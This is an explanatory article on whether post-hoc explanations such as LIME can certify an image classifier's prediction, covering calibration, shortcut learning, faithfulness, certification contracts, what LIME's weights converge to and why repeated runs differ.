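# Post-hoc explanations such as LIME and whether they can certify a model's prediction

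## What it means to explain a prediction and to certify it

Post-hoc explanation methods report which parts of an input pushed a trained machine-learning model towards a particular prediction. For images, they usually show these parts as a coloured overlay. The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They proposed it for choosing between models, for repairing bad ones and, more ambitiously, for deciding whether to act on a particular output. That last use raises the question of whether an explanation can certify a prediction, which depends a good deal on what "explain", "trust" and "certify" mean.

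### What an image classifier puts out

An image classifier takes in a photograph, as a grid of numbers with three colour values per pixel, and returns a list of scores, one for each class that its developers chose before training. Take a photo of a husky standing on snow, and a classifier with two classes, "husky" and "wolf". The last layer of the network computes a raw number z for each class, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into scores:

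score of class k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The scores are never negative and always add up to one. If the raw number for "wolf" exceeds the one for "husky" by 2, "wolf" scores 0.88 and "husky" 0.12. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score, so it labels the husky "wolf".

A score of 0.88 for "wolf" means an 88 per cent chance that the animal is a wolf only if the classifier is calibrated, so that about 88 of every 100 predictions with that score are right. *Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines* (2020) calls such scores "pseudoprobabilities", since they need not match any real chance of being right. One reason is that a classifier must divide its scores among a fixed list of classes. A classifier for cats and dogs has to divide them between "cat" and "dog" even for a picture of a cactus, an example from *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning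 & Deep Learning* (2024). Another reason is that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce its training penalty by pushing the winning scores higher, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explained in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They found that the networks of their day gave scores that were too high. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that several newer networks give scores that are too low on ordinary test photographs, so a user cannot assume the direction of the error.

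### Explanations, heatmaps and shortcuts

Someone who doubts the label "wolf" may want to know where it came from. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes transparency, which means understanding how a model works, from post-hoc explanation. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a prediction, produced after training without changing the model. It describes how the model behaved, but often doesn't reveal the internal computation. It is useful in practice because it works for opaque models without reducing their accuracy.

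LIME's explanations are also local, meaning that each one explains a single prediction, not the model's behaviour as a whole. An explanation of the husky photo may show that snow counted towards "wolf" here, but not how the classifier handles a wolf in a forest. Ribeiro and colleagues stated that features that matter near one input may not matter overall, and vice versa. Lipton warned that the neighbourhood can be very small, since changing a single pixel may produce a very different explanation.

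To explain an image, LIME greys out combinations of superpixels (patches of adjacent, similar pixels) and fits a simple model to the resulting scores. This gives an attribution, a number for each part of the input that represents its contribution to the output. An attribution drawn over the image is called a heatmap, or saliency map. Other methods build heatmaps from the gradient, the rate at which a class score changes as each pixel changes. Suppose the heatmap for the husky photo is bright over the snow and dark over the dog.

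Snow could then be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the available data but has no lasting connection with it. If the wolves in the training photos stand on snow and the huskies do not, a rule that detects snow will separate the two classes. Ribeiro and colleagues trained such a classifier on purpose, to find out whether people would notice. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes unplanned cases. Networks that recognised cows on grass failed on cows at the beach. A pneumonia detector had learned to identify the hospital that took the X-ray, in part from a metal token on the scan, and did reasonably well by combining this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. Its performance dropped on scans from new hospitals. A distribution shift is a change like these between the data developers used to build and test a model and the data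 it receives in use, and photos taken in summer could be such a shift for the husky classifier.

### Two senses of trust

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed. A doctor deciding what to prescribe after a model predicts flu faces the first problem, while a hospital considering the software faces the second. For the doctor, the LIME paper offers an explanation of that one prediction, showing that sneezing and headache counted for flu and the absence of fatigue counted against it. For the hospital, it offers a set of explained predictions, which an algorithm picks so that together they cover the features that matter most across the data.

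An explanation can increase trust in a model even when nobody should act on the prediction it explains, as an example in "Why Should I Trust You?" shows. Google's Inception network scored a picture at 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". The guitar was acoustic. LIME highlighted the fretboard as the evidence for "electric guitar", and the paper concluded that such an explanation enhances trust in the classifier "even if the top predicted class is wrong", because the classifier was not acting unreasonably.

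The phrase "trust a prediction" is also used somewhat inconsistently. In *LIME*, a blog post of April 2016, Ribeiro asked whether one trusts that a particular prediction is correct. That is a stricter test than whether one would act on it, because people often act sensibly on uncertain predictions when little is at stake, as in choosing a film.

Both senses of trust describe an attitude of the user. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) distinguish this attitude from trustworthiness, which is the model's ability to meet a stated contract, such as accuracy on a certain kind of input. They consider trust warranted only when trustworthiness causes it. One could test this by secretly making the model worse and checking whether the user's trust falls, which it would not if the trust came from a polished interface.

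### Why held-out accuracy seemed insufficient

Developers usually judge whether to trust a model by its held-out accuracy. They set aside part of their labelled data, train on the rest, and count how many of the set-aside examples the model gets right. Ribeiro and colleagues accepted this measurement but argued that accuracy can be high for reasons that disappear in use. Information may leak into the data, as in a medical data set where the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the diagnosis in both the training and held-out portions. The data in use may also differ from the test data. Finally, accuracy may be the wrong target. A site that recommends articles, for example, might prefer a less accurate model that ignores signs of clickbait, because it wants readers to come back.

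Their clearest evidence comes from a classifier trained to separate posts about atheism from posts about Christianity in 20 Newsgroups, a standard benchmark. They trained a second version on data from which they had removed many features that would not generalise. On held-out posts, the original was right 94.0% of the time and the cleaned version 88.6%. On new web pages about the two subjects, 819 for each, the original was right 57.3% of the time and the cleaned version 69.0%. The original had relied on words such as "Posting", part of the message header, which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them about atheism. Anyone who chose by held-out accuracy would have chosen the worse classifier. However, it was accuracy on better data that showed which classifier was worse, so the experiment is evidence against using test sets from the same source as the training data much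 more than against testing in general.

A toy example from Geirhos and colleagues shows why. They trained a network to tell stars from moons in images where the stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. A network could solve this task by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller. A held-out set from the same source has the same regularities, so all three rules score equally well on it. The network had learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects. Similarly, if every wolf in the held-out photos stands on snow, accuracy on those photos can't distinguish a snow detector from a wolf detector.

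### Four questions about one heatmap

The husky photo, its label "wolf" and its heatmap with the bright snow give rise to four questions:

1. Is the explanation faithful to the model?
2. How much does the model rely on the marked region?
3. Is that region a legitimate basis for the label?
4. Is this prediction correct?

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what actually drives the model's output. It differs from plausibility, which is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person. A heatmap that highlighted the husky's muzzle and ears would look reasonable to most people even if the network had used only the snow. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls it dangerous to confuse the two and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. *Trust in AI* (2022) points out that users must therefore decide whether to trust the explanation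 as well as the model. No one can observe faithfulness directly. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, such as the same husky on grass. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the existing tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and regards the question as still open.

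Reliance, a property of the model rather than the heatmap, is how much the output depends on a region under a stated intervention. If painting grass over the snow lowers the score for "wolf" from 0.88 to 0.20, the model relies heavily on the snow under that intervention. Painting the snow flat grey might produce a different drop, so a reliance figure means little without the replacement value, the content that stands in for the removed region. A heatmap could correctly rank the snow as the most important patch even if removing it would move the score by only 0.03.

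Inspecting the model can't settle whether snow is a legitimate basis for the label, because that depends on facts about wolves and huskies and on what the classifier is for. Snow carries real information in a reserve where wolves appear only in winter, but it is a shortcut in an app meant to identify any animal anywhere. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", although people often have firm expectations. According to Jacovi and colleagues, an explanation leads a user to trust a model only if the user understands the model's true reasoning and that reasoning agrees with what the user already considers acceptable. A layperson with no view on what counts as good evidence in a specialist task therefore can't gain trust this way, however simple the model is.

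Finally, whether a prediction is correct depends on which animal is actually in the image. The same snow rule that mislabels the husky will correctly label a wolf on snow. O'Reilly's *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, a plainer account by the method's inventors, describes the prediction for a newsgroup post as correct "for the wrong reasons". The guitar example is the opposite case, with a reasonable region and a wrong label. The word "trustworthy" can hide this difference between having good reasons and being correct. In one simulation, the LIME paper treats a randomly chosen quarter of the features as untrustworthy, and calls a prediction untrustworthy if removing those features changes it. This definition doesn't use the true label, so a "trustworthy" prediction could be false.

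### What a certificate has to state

In commerce, certification is a third party's attestation about a product, process, system or person, according to the international standard quoted in IAF's *What is certification?* (2021). An attestation is a statement that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are met. The requirements can concern almost anything, including how a company manages food safety. According to a note in the standard, reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, an attestation is not in itself a legal guarantee.

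For a prediction, the word needs a narrower meaning: to certify is to give a guarantee about the prediction, with stated assumptions and a stated error rate. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, write out one such contract for classifiers that answer only when a reliability score is high enough and otherwise abstain. Let R_j be the share of errors among the answered cases in group j. The contract is

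P(R_j ≤ α for every certified group j) ≥ 1 − δ

With α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, each certified group is certified to have at least 90% right answers, and the chance that the procedure issues any false certificate is at most 5%. That chance is calculated over random draws of a fresh, independent sample of labelled cases. Before drawing the sample, the developers must fix the reliability score, the groups, the order in which they will try thresholds, and the distribution to which the guarantee applies. The certificate covers the husky photo only as a member of a group.

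Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2025), in *Proofs as Explanations*, certify a single label instead. Their certificate is a set of training examples such that every classifier in a given family that makes at most b mistakes on the set gives the new input the same label. If the true labelling rule belongs to that family and at most b of the training examples are corrupt, the label must be correct. These are strong assumptions for photographs of dogs, but they are explicit. Most theoretical work on tampered training data, as Blum and colleagues point out, certifies only that a prediction stays the same under small changes to the training set, which could be true of the husky's incorrect "wolf" label.

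A certificate must therefore address whether the prediction is correct. A guarantee that a heatmap is faithful, or that the model relies on a region to a certain degree, does not establish this. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* that certifying predictions does not certify explanations either. They take two models that are identical except that one gives weight to a feature that never occurs in the certification data. Both models produce the same outputs on those data, so they have the same accuracy, calibration and any other measure that depends only on inputs, labels and outputs. If the feature were a red collar, and no animal in the certification photos wore one, both models could earn the same certificate but label a husky with a red collar differently.

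## How LIME works on an image and what its weights mean

We need to know what the weights in a LIME heatmap measure before we can judge whether the heatmap is faithful. Their meaning depends on how LIME alters the image and what kind of model it fits to the classifier's outputs.

### The procedure step by step

Suppose a user wants to know why a classifier gave the husky photo a high score for "wolf". Write f(x) for the "wolf" score of an image x. LIME only has to submit images and read off f(x), so it needs no access to the inside of the network. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out what the published software does by default:

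1. It cuts the photo into d superpixels with an algorithm called quickshift, which describes each pixel by three numbers for colour and two for position and groups pixels that lie close together in this five-dimensional space. The photographs in one of their experiments had about 60 superpixels on average.
2. It prepares a replacement for each superpixel, a flat patch in that superpixel's mean colour. The user can choose one fixed colour instead, such as black.
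3. It makes 1,000 altered copies of the photo. For each copy it flips a fair coin for every superpixel, and either leaves the superpixel on (original content) or switches it off (replacement). A list z of d ones and zeros records the result.
4. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the "wolf" score.
5. It gives each copy a sample weight π, which is higher the fewer superpixels are off.
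6. It fits a linear surrogate model, g(z) = β_0 + β_1 z_1 + … + β_d z_d, which predicts the score from the ones and zeros. Copies with a higher sample weight count for more in the fit.
7. It highlights the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients, usually the top five.

The coefficient β_j is the weight, or attribution, of superpixel j. A user can also display the most negative weights in another colour to see which regions counted against "wolf".

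The fit in step 6 is one case of the general objective that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed. They choose the model g, from a family of simple models, that minimises

Σ_i π_i (f(x_i) − g(z_i))² + Ω(g)

where x_i is the i-th altered copy and z_i its list of ones and zeros. The sum measures how badly g imitates the classifier on the copies, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In the 2016 paper the penalty is infinite for any linear model with more than K non-zero weights. Finding the best such model exactly is intractable, so they approximate it in two stages, a procedure they call K-Lasso. Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, selects K superpixels, and a least-squares fit then sets their weights.

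The default software uses ridge regression instead, with the penalty λ Σ β_j² and λ = 1. This shrinks every weight slightly and removes none. As the first term of the objective grows with the number of samples and the penalty only with the number of superpixels, Garreau and Mardaoui treat λ as zero in their analysis. The paper and the software differ at several other steps too:

| Step | LIME paper | Default software |
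|---|---|---|
| Superpixels | any standard algorithm | quickshift |
| Replacement | grey | mean colour of the superpixel |
| Sampling | draw how many superpixels to keep, then which ones | flip a coin for each superpixel |
| Closeness to the photo | distance between pixel values | cosine distance between on/off lists |
| Fit | K-Lasso | ridge regression, λ = 1 |
| Samples | 15,000 in text experiments | 1,000 |
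| Superpixels shown | 10 in the guitar example | usually 5 |

Other researchers have since changed nearly every step of LIME. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) sorts more than twenty variants by the step they modify. US-LIME changes how the samples count, while NormLIME combines many explanations into one estimate of which features affect the model's predictions overall. Calling an image "a LIME heatmap" is therefore an incomplete description without the settings used to produce it.

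### How local the explanation is

The sample weights are what should make LIME's explanations local. The default formula, called the kernel, uses the cosine distance between a copy's list z and the list of all ones, which represents the untouched photo. If s of the d superpixels are off, Garreau and Mardaoui show that the sample weight is

π = exp( −(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²) )

where ν is the kernel width, 0.25 by default. With half the superpixels off, the square root is 0.71, the distance is 0.29, and the sample weight is 0.50. So a copy in which half of the husky photo is missing counts half as much as the photo itself. With a tenth of the superpixels off the sample weight is 0.98, and with three quarters off it is still 0.14.

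This matters more because the coin flips hardly ever produce a copy that resembles the original. With 60 superpixels, about 97 per cent of copies have between 22 and 38 off, and a copy with five or fewer off would turn up about once in 190 billion draws. Under the sampling scheme in the LIME paper, which first draws the number of superpixels to keep, roughly one copy in ten would be that close. The default kernel does little to make up for the difference, since weighting the samples raises the average share of superpixels left on from 50 per cent to only about 51 per cent.

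In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) measured how far LIME's copies lie from the original photo in pixel values. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, the copies were about 0.7 times as far from the original as an all-zero image would be. They also objected that the copies all lie in one direction from the original, towards the replacement, so the fit covers only part of the classifier's behaviour around the photo. They concluded that an explanation can't be local unless its samples are close to the original, however it weights them.

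*GLIME* also attributes LIME's instability to sample weights close to zero, such as 10⁻⁷⁰ for a copy with 10 of 20 superpixels off. This figure assumes a kernel that depends on the number of superpixels removed. The default kernel that Garreau and Mardaoui describe uses cosine distance and gives the same copy a sample weight of 0.50. The objection about distance applies to both kernels, but the explanation based on near-zero sample weights holds only for the kernel in *GLIME*.

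Counting superpixels also ignores their size. Switching off a superpixel that covers a third of the sky reduces a copy's closeness to the original exactly as much as switching off one that covers the tip of an ear. According to the documentation of visualime, a reimplementation of LIME for images, cosine distance is only a rough approximation, and a poor one when the segments differ greatly in size.

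### What the weights converge to

Two runs of LIME on the same photo use different coin flips and give somewhat different weights. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that, as the number of samples grows, the weights settle around fixed values, and they derived a formula for these values. It is cumbersome in general but simple when the kernel is so wide that all copies count equally:

β_j = 2 ( E[f | j on] − E[f] )

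E[f] is the average score over all combinations of superpixels, and E[f | j on] is the average over those with superpixel j on. Superpixel j is on in half of the combinations, so the formula equals the average score with j on minus the average score with j off. If copies that include a patch of snow score 0.60 for "wolf" on average and copies without it score 0.35, the patch's weight is 0.25.

This quantity was already known in cooperative game theory as the Banzhaf value, which measures how much a player adds to a coalition, averaged over all possible coalitions. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) credits Hammer and Holzman (1992) with linking it to an unweighted linear fit. The limit is a good guide to LIME in practice. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) compares the two numerically for 10 to 25 features and finds almost no difference at the default widths. It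 uses a somewhat wider kernel for images than Garreau and Mardaoui, but even their narrower kernel shifts the average copy only slightly.

A LIME weight measures a patch's average effect on the score across copies of the photo in which about half of the other patches are also missing. It doesn't measure how much the score would drop if only that patch were removed from the original photo.

The formula has several reassuring consequences. If a superpixel doesn't affect the classifier's score, the average score is the same with it on or off, so its weight is zero in the wide-kernel limit. Weights are also additive, so if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its LIME weights are the sums of theirs, apart from sampling noise and the small effect of the ridge penalty. It follows that if a classifier has only two classes, "wolf" and "husky", and their scores add up to one,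 each superpixel's weights for the two classes are equal and opposite.

The clearest result concerns linear models, which multiply each pixel value x_u by a coefficient λ_u and add up the products. For these, Garreau and Mardaoui found that

β_j = Σ λ_u (ξ_u − ξ̄_u), summed over the pixels u in superpixel j

where ξ_u is the pixel's value in the photo and ξ̄_u its value in the replacement. This is exactly how much the score falls when the replacement takes the place of superpixel j. The formula holds for any kernel width, and the surrogate reproduces the model's score on the original photo. For a linear model, then, the weights measure reliance under the stated intervention, and "local" and "global" come to the same thing.

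### The same snow in one superpixel or in four

Deep networks aren't linear, and even for a simple non-linear model, LIME's weights may not match how much the model relies on each superpixel. Garreau and Mardaoui studied shape detectors, which output 1 if every pixel in a fixed set is brighter than a threshold and 0 otherwise. One such detector might output 1 for "wolf" only if a certain patch of snow is completely visible. If LIME replaces superpixels with black, hiding any part of the snow changes the output to 0.

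If the snow lies within one superpixel, that superpixel has weight 1 and all others have weight 0, as they should. If quickshift splits the snow among p superpixels, the detector fires only when all p are on. When a given snow superpixel is on, the other p − 1 are also on with probability 1/2^(p−1), and when it is off, the detector never fires. The weight of each snow superpixel is therefore about 1/2^(p−1), which is 1/2 for two superpixels and 1/8 for four. In their test on a handwritten digit, with 1,000 samples and default settings apart from black replacement, five repeated runs gave weights close to these predictions.

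The model relies on the snow to the same degree however LIME divides the photo. Painting the whole patch black lowers the score from 1 to 0, and so does painting over any one piece of it. But even if only a few pixels of the snow cross into a neighbouring superpixel, p rises from 1 to 2 and the weight halves, and the neighbour gets the same weight as the superpixel that contains nearly all the snow.

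Other ways of summarising the same on/off experiments would give different numbers. Leave-one-out switches off a single superpixel and records the drop in score. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* argues, with numerical support but no proof, that LIME approaches leave-one-out when the kernel becomes very narrow. The Shapley value adds the superpixels back one at a time and averages each one's contribution over all possible orders. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes KernelSHAP, a popular method for estimating Shapley values, as LIME with a particular kernel and no penalty. It also points out that LIME's own kernel does not satisfy the Shapley axioms. One axiom requires the weights to add up to the difference between the scores of the photo and the fully replaced image. For the snow detector, that difference is 1.

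| Superpixels sharing the snow | LIME weight of each (wide kernel) | Shapley value of each | Leave-one-out drop for each | Surrogate's score for the original photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.04 |

The last column follows from the same limit. With the snow in four pieces, the surrogate predicts 0.31 for the photo being explained, while the detector outputs 1. More samples would not help, because the prediction converges to 0.31. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, found the same kind of failure on tabular benchmarks, where LIME's surrogate systematically missed the model's output at the explained input. They propose fitting a linear model that must match the output there. This would remove the mismatch in the last column, but a linear model still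 could not behave like a detector that needs all its pieces at once.

The distortion can change the order of the regions as well as the size of their weights. Imagine a classifier whose "wolf" score is the sum of 0.8 if all the snow is visible and 0.2 if the muzzle is visible. The snow falls into four superpixels and the muzzle into one. Because LIME's weights are additive, each snow superpixel has weight 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.1, and the muzzle has weight 0.2. A heatmap coloured by weight would show the muzzle as twice as important as any patch of snow, although painting over the snow would lower the score by 0.8 and painting over the muzzle would lower it by only 0.2. The four snow weights add up to only 0.4, so a user who grouped the patches by eye would still underestimate the snow's effect by half.

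The developers nevertheless encourage users to read the weights as changes in the score. Their software's README, reproduced on the code-browsing site uithub, includes the example of a newsgroup post with a score of 0.58 for atheism, in which the word "Host" has a weight of 0.14 and "NNTP" a weight of 0.11. To predict the score without the two words, the developers advise subtracting their weights, which gives 0.33 (the README misprints it as 0.31). According to the accompanying blog post, a very similar subtraction came close to the classifier's actual output, as one would expect where the effects of the words roughly add up. For snow in four pieces, the same subtraction predicts a score of 0.875 after one piece is removed, but the true score is 0.

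Averaging over many combinations helps when evidence is redundant. If a classifier outputs 1 when at least one of two snow patches is visible, removing either patch alone doesn't change the output, so leave-one-out gives both a value of zero. LIME instead gives each a weight of 0.5. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly observed that a simple rival method that removed one feature at a time did badly on decision trees, where changing a single feature often has no effect.

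### Why the sample bound guarantees nothing at the default settings

The convergence theorem includes a number of samples that is enough for a given accuracy. Suppose the user wants the whole list of estimated weights to be within a distance ε of its limit, with probability at least 1 − η. For a score between 0 and 1 and any reasonable ε, the condition is

n ≥ 2²¹ · d⁷ · e^(4/ν²) · log(8d/η) / ε²

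The required number of samples grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels and exponentially as the kernel narrows. At the default width of ν = 0.25, the exponential factor e^(4/ν²) is e⁶⁴, or about 6 × 10²⁷. For 60 superpixels, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the bound requires about 3 × 10⁴⁹ samples, while LIME's default is 1,000. Sixty superpixels have only about 10¹⁸ on/off combinations, so running the classifier on every possible copy would give the exact limit with far fewer runs than the bound requires. The bound would exceed 10¹⁸ even without its exponential factor.

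The exponential comes from a pessimistic step in the proof. Garreau and Mardaoui bound every sample weight from below by the smallest possible weight, that of a copy with every superpixel off. At the default width this is e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003, while nearly all sampled copies have weights between 0.3 and 0.7. The proof then raises the resulting bound to a high power. They acknowledge that the theorem gives poor control when there are many superpixels or the kernel is narrow, and they think the same technique is unlikely to improve the rate much.

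The bound gives a sufficient number of samples, not a necessary one, so 1,000 may still be enough. The experiment with the handwritten digit suggests that 1,000 can be plenty for a simple detector. For a deep network on a photograph, though, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the weights from one run at default settings are close to the limit, and only repeated runs can show how much they vary. Even a fully converged weight would have the meaning and the distortions that the limit formula describes.

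### What LIME cannot show

Ribeiro and colleagues noted that the presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photos as "retro", because the model is responding to a property of the whole image. LIME's output for such a model depends on what replaces the removed superpixels. By default, LIME fills each one with its mean colour, which is still sepia, so the score hardly changes and all weights are close to zero. Replacing them with grey is arguably worse. If the model measures the average tone of the image, greying out a superpixel lowers the score in proportion to its area, and LIME highlights the largest superpixels as though they contained something special.

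LIME can also give an important region a weight near zero if switching it off barely changes it, as Garreau and Mardaoui warn. A smooth patch of snow, for example, stays white when it is replaced with its mean colour. In their theorem on shape detectors, a superpixel counts only if its replacement would fail the detector's brightness test. If a detector looks for pixels brighter than 0.5 and each snow superpixel has a mean brightness of 0.9, the detector will therefore fire on every copy, and LIME will give the snow a weight of exactly zero even though the detector uses nothing else.

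The formula for linear models leads to the same conclusion. If a model gives equal coefficients to all pixels in a superpixel, the pixels' differences from their mean cancel out, and the weight is zero however large the coefficients are. The LIME paper revealed the shortcut in its husky classifier using grey patches, which do remove snow. The default software could miss such a shortcut.

A different replacement colour hides different regions. Black, for example, hides dark ones. In another experiment, Garreau and Mardaoui built a linear model with its largest coefficients in the lower right corner of an image of a handwritten digit. The pixels there were already black, so LIME gave the corner a weight of zero.

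*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) replaced the flat patches with content that an image generator creates to match the surroundings. One reason was that grey patches can remove too much. In one freight car photo, greying out background superpixels cut the score for "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.003, although the car was still in view. Greyed-out copies look unlike anything in the training data, which also complicates tests of faithfulness.

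Covering a region with grey can also remove too little information. Agarwal and Nguyen greyed out the bird in 1,000 photographs, and a classifier still named the species correctly in 13.3 per cent of them, presumably helped by the outline. The figure was 8.9 per cent when they filled the region with generated content instead. But a generator that matches a hole to its surroundings may well fill a gap in a snowfield with more snow, so removing the patch again makes no difference. No replacement value suits every feature, so a low weight on a region is weak evidence that the model ignores it.

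Finally, a faithful linear explanation may not exist. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this for models that are strongly non-linear even near the photo. The detector with snow in four pieces is a moderate case. In a more extreme case, a model outputs 1 if two patches match in colour and 0 if they don't. Both patches in the photo are snow, so the output is 1. If LIME replaces both with grey, they still match, but if it replaces only one, they differ. Each patch is therefore present equally often in copies that score 1 and copies that score 0, so both get a weight of zero, even though replacing either one alone with grey would change the output from 1 to 0.

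Ribeiro and colleagues suggested giving the user an estimate of how well the surrogate fits the altered copies. A common measure is R², the share of the variation in the scores that the surrogate accounts for. With a wide kernel, R² is 1 for snow in one superpixel, 0.27 for snow in four, and 0 for the two matching patches, so users could rightly take a low value as a warning. Tan and colleagues show a photograph from their experiments on which LIME's R² is close to zero.

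But the safeguard doesn't work for the other two blind spots. If the score is the same on every copy, as with the sepia model or the bright snow under mean-colour replacement, a surrogate with all weights at zero fits perfectly. A good fit shows only that the surrogate imitates the classifier on the copies LIME made, and those copies may not vary the feature that matters.

### The link to integrated gradients

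For smooth models, Garreau and Mardaoui found that LIME's weights should roughly equal the integrated gradients added up over each superpixel. The integrated gradients method blends the photo gradually into a baseline image, averages the model's gradient along the way, and multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between the pixel's values in the two images. It uses an average because the gradient at a single image is a poor basis for a linear approximation, partly because it can be almost zero when a network is very confident. Garreau and Mardaoui derived their result by taking LIME's replacement image as the baseline and applying their linear formula to the averaged gradients.

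They tested this prediction by comparing the top five superpixels from each method using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of superpixels on both lists by the number on either. Two random lists would score about 0.05. On 1,000 small images from the CIFAR-10 benchmark, the index was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and between 0.71 and 0.81 for three deeper ones. On 1,000 larger photographs, they used three standard pre-trained networks, and the index was 0.43 for MobileNetV2, 0.42 for DenseNet121 and 0.35 for InceptionV3. An index of 0.35 means the lists typically share two or three of their five superpixels. Even where the lists agreed, the values of the weights differed considerably.

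The overlap is far above chance, which suggests that LIME's top superpixels reflect something about the network and not just random sampling. The approximation is also useful in practice because it needed only 20 gradient computations, while LIME needed 1,000 runs of the classifier. The connection fails for models that are not smooth. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so integrated gradients gives zero for every pixel, while LIME can still produce nonzero weights.

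Garreau and Mardaoui did not test which method gives the better explanation. Agreement between the two methods is weaker support than it may seem, because both compare the photo with the same replacement image. Both therefore give a value near zero to a patch of smooth snow that already looks like its mean colour.

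## Why explanations of the same prediction differ

A user can get many different heatmaps for the husky photo's "wolf" label by changing LIME's random seed, the superpixels, the explanation method or the network. Only some of these differences come from errors. Each method defines a quantity for every region, such as the average effect of a patch of snow on the "wolf" score, and a heatmap is wrong if its numbers don't match that quantity. Two heatmaps that estimate different quantities, or describe different networks, can both be right.

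### Random sampling

Two LIME runs with the same settings estimate the same explanation, the one LIME would reach with unlimited altered copies of the input, so if they differ, at least one is in error. In *BayLIME*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) explained one prediction of "Bernese mountain dog" three times, with 100 altered copies per run, and got three noticeably different sets of top superpixels. Each run took about 20 seconds, and the time grew in proportion to the number of copies, so users who limit the copies to save time get noisier explanations. Tan and colleagues show a photo for which two seeds gave explanations with a Jaccard index below 0.4 even after 16,384 copies. This is probably due largely to their kernel, which gives most copies a sample weight near zero.

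The noise can also be modest. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports running LIME ten times on each of 100 images, with the superpixels held fixed. Agreement on the ranking of the top ten superpixels, measured by Kendall's W, averaged 0.889, where 1 means identical rankings. Two variants that fill the removed superpixels with generated content scored 0.852 and 0.723, so more realistic replacements did not make the explanations more repeatable.

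A formula by Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, helps to show when noise matters. After n copies, the variance of a LIME weight is roughly

4s² / (π̄n)

where s² is the surrogate's weighted mean squared error and π̄ is the average sample weight. With s² = 0.04, π̄ = 0.5 and the default 1,000 copies, the standard deviation is about 0.018. That hardly affects a superpixel with a weight of 0.30. But two superpixels with limits of 0.05 and 0.04 would swap places in about a third of runs, and the lower ranks of a top-five list often contain such near-ties.

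Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, studied this noise along with the uncertainty that comes from the choice of settings and from differences between inputs. They used text and tabular data, and usually ran LIME 100 times per input. In a test on posts from electronics and cryptography newsgroups, LIME kept selecting "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" for one post, which made the classifier look sensible. For another post, it selected uninformative words. This difference need not be an error, since a classifier may well use good evidence for one post and poor evidence for another.

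Zhang and colleagues created an artificial data set in which a decision tree divided the inputs into six regions and three of eight features determined the label within each region. LIME mostly selected the features that separated the regions, and in some regions it missed the features that determined the label there. In one of these regions, LIME found the three local features when the samples were drawn ten times closer to the input. More samples at the original distance would not have helped, because LIME was estimating the effect of features over too wide a neighbourhood. Repeated runs can therefore agree on an explanation that is no use for the input in question. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless called their explanations of a model of criminal risk scores trustworthy, partly because the same features kept appearing.

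### Repairs for LIME's instability

Drawing more copies reduces the noise. S-LIME, which Zhou, Hooker and Wang published in 2021, automates this by using a statistical test to decide how many copies it needs for a repeat run to select the same features. In one comparison on tabular data in *ITL-LIME* (2025), the features that S-LIME selected in repeated runs overlapped by 0.97, against 0.79 for LIME. ITL-LIME reached 1.00 by using real examples in place of random ones. However, fixing LIME's random seed would also make repeated runs match perfectly, without reducing the error in the weights.

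BayLIME starts from a prior guess about each weight and updates it with LIME's samples. In the simplest case, with a single superpixel that is on in half of n equally weighted copies, the result is

β = (λμ₀ + ½αwn · β̂) / (λ + ½αwn)

where μ₀ is the guess, β̂ is the estimate from the samples, λ expresses confidence in the guess, w is the sample weight and α is the precision of the observations. Suppose the guess is 0.30, the samples suggest 0.10, λ is 50 and αw is 1. After 100 copies the result is 0.20, halfway between the two, and after 1,000 copies it is 0.12.

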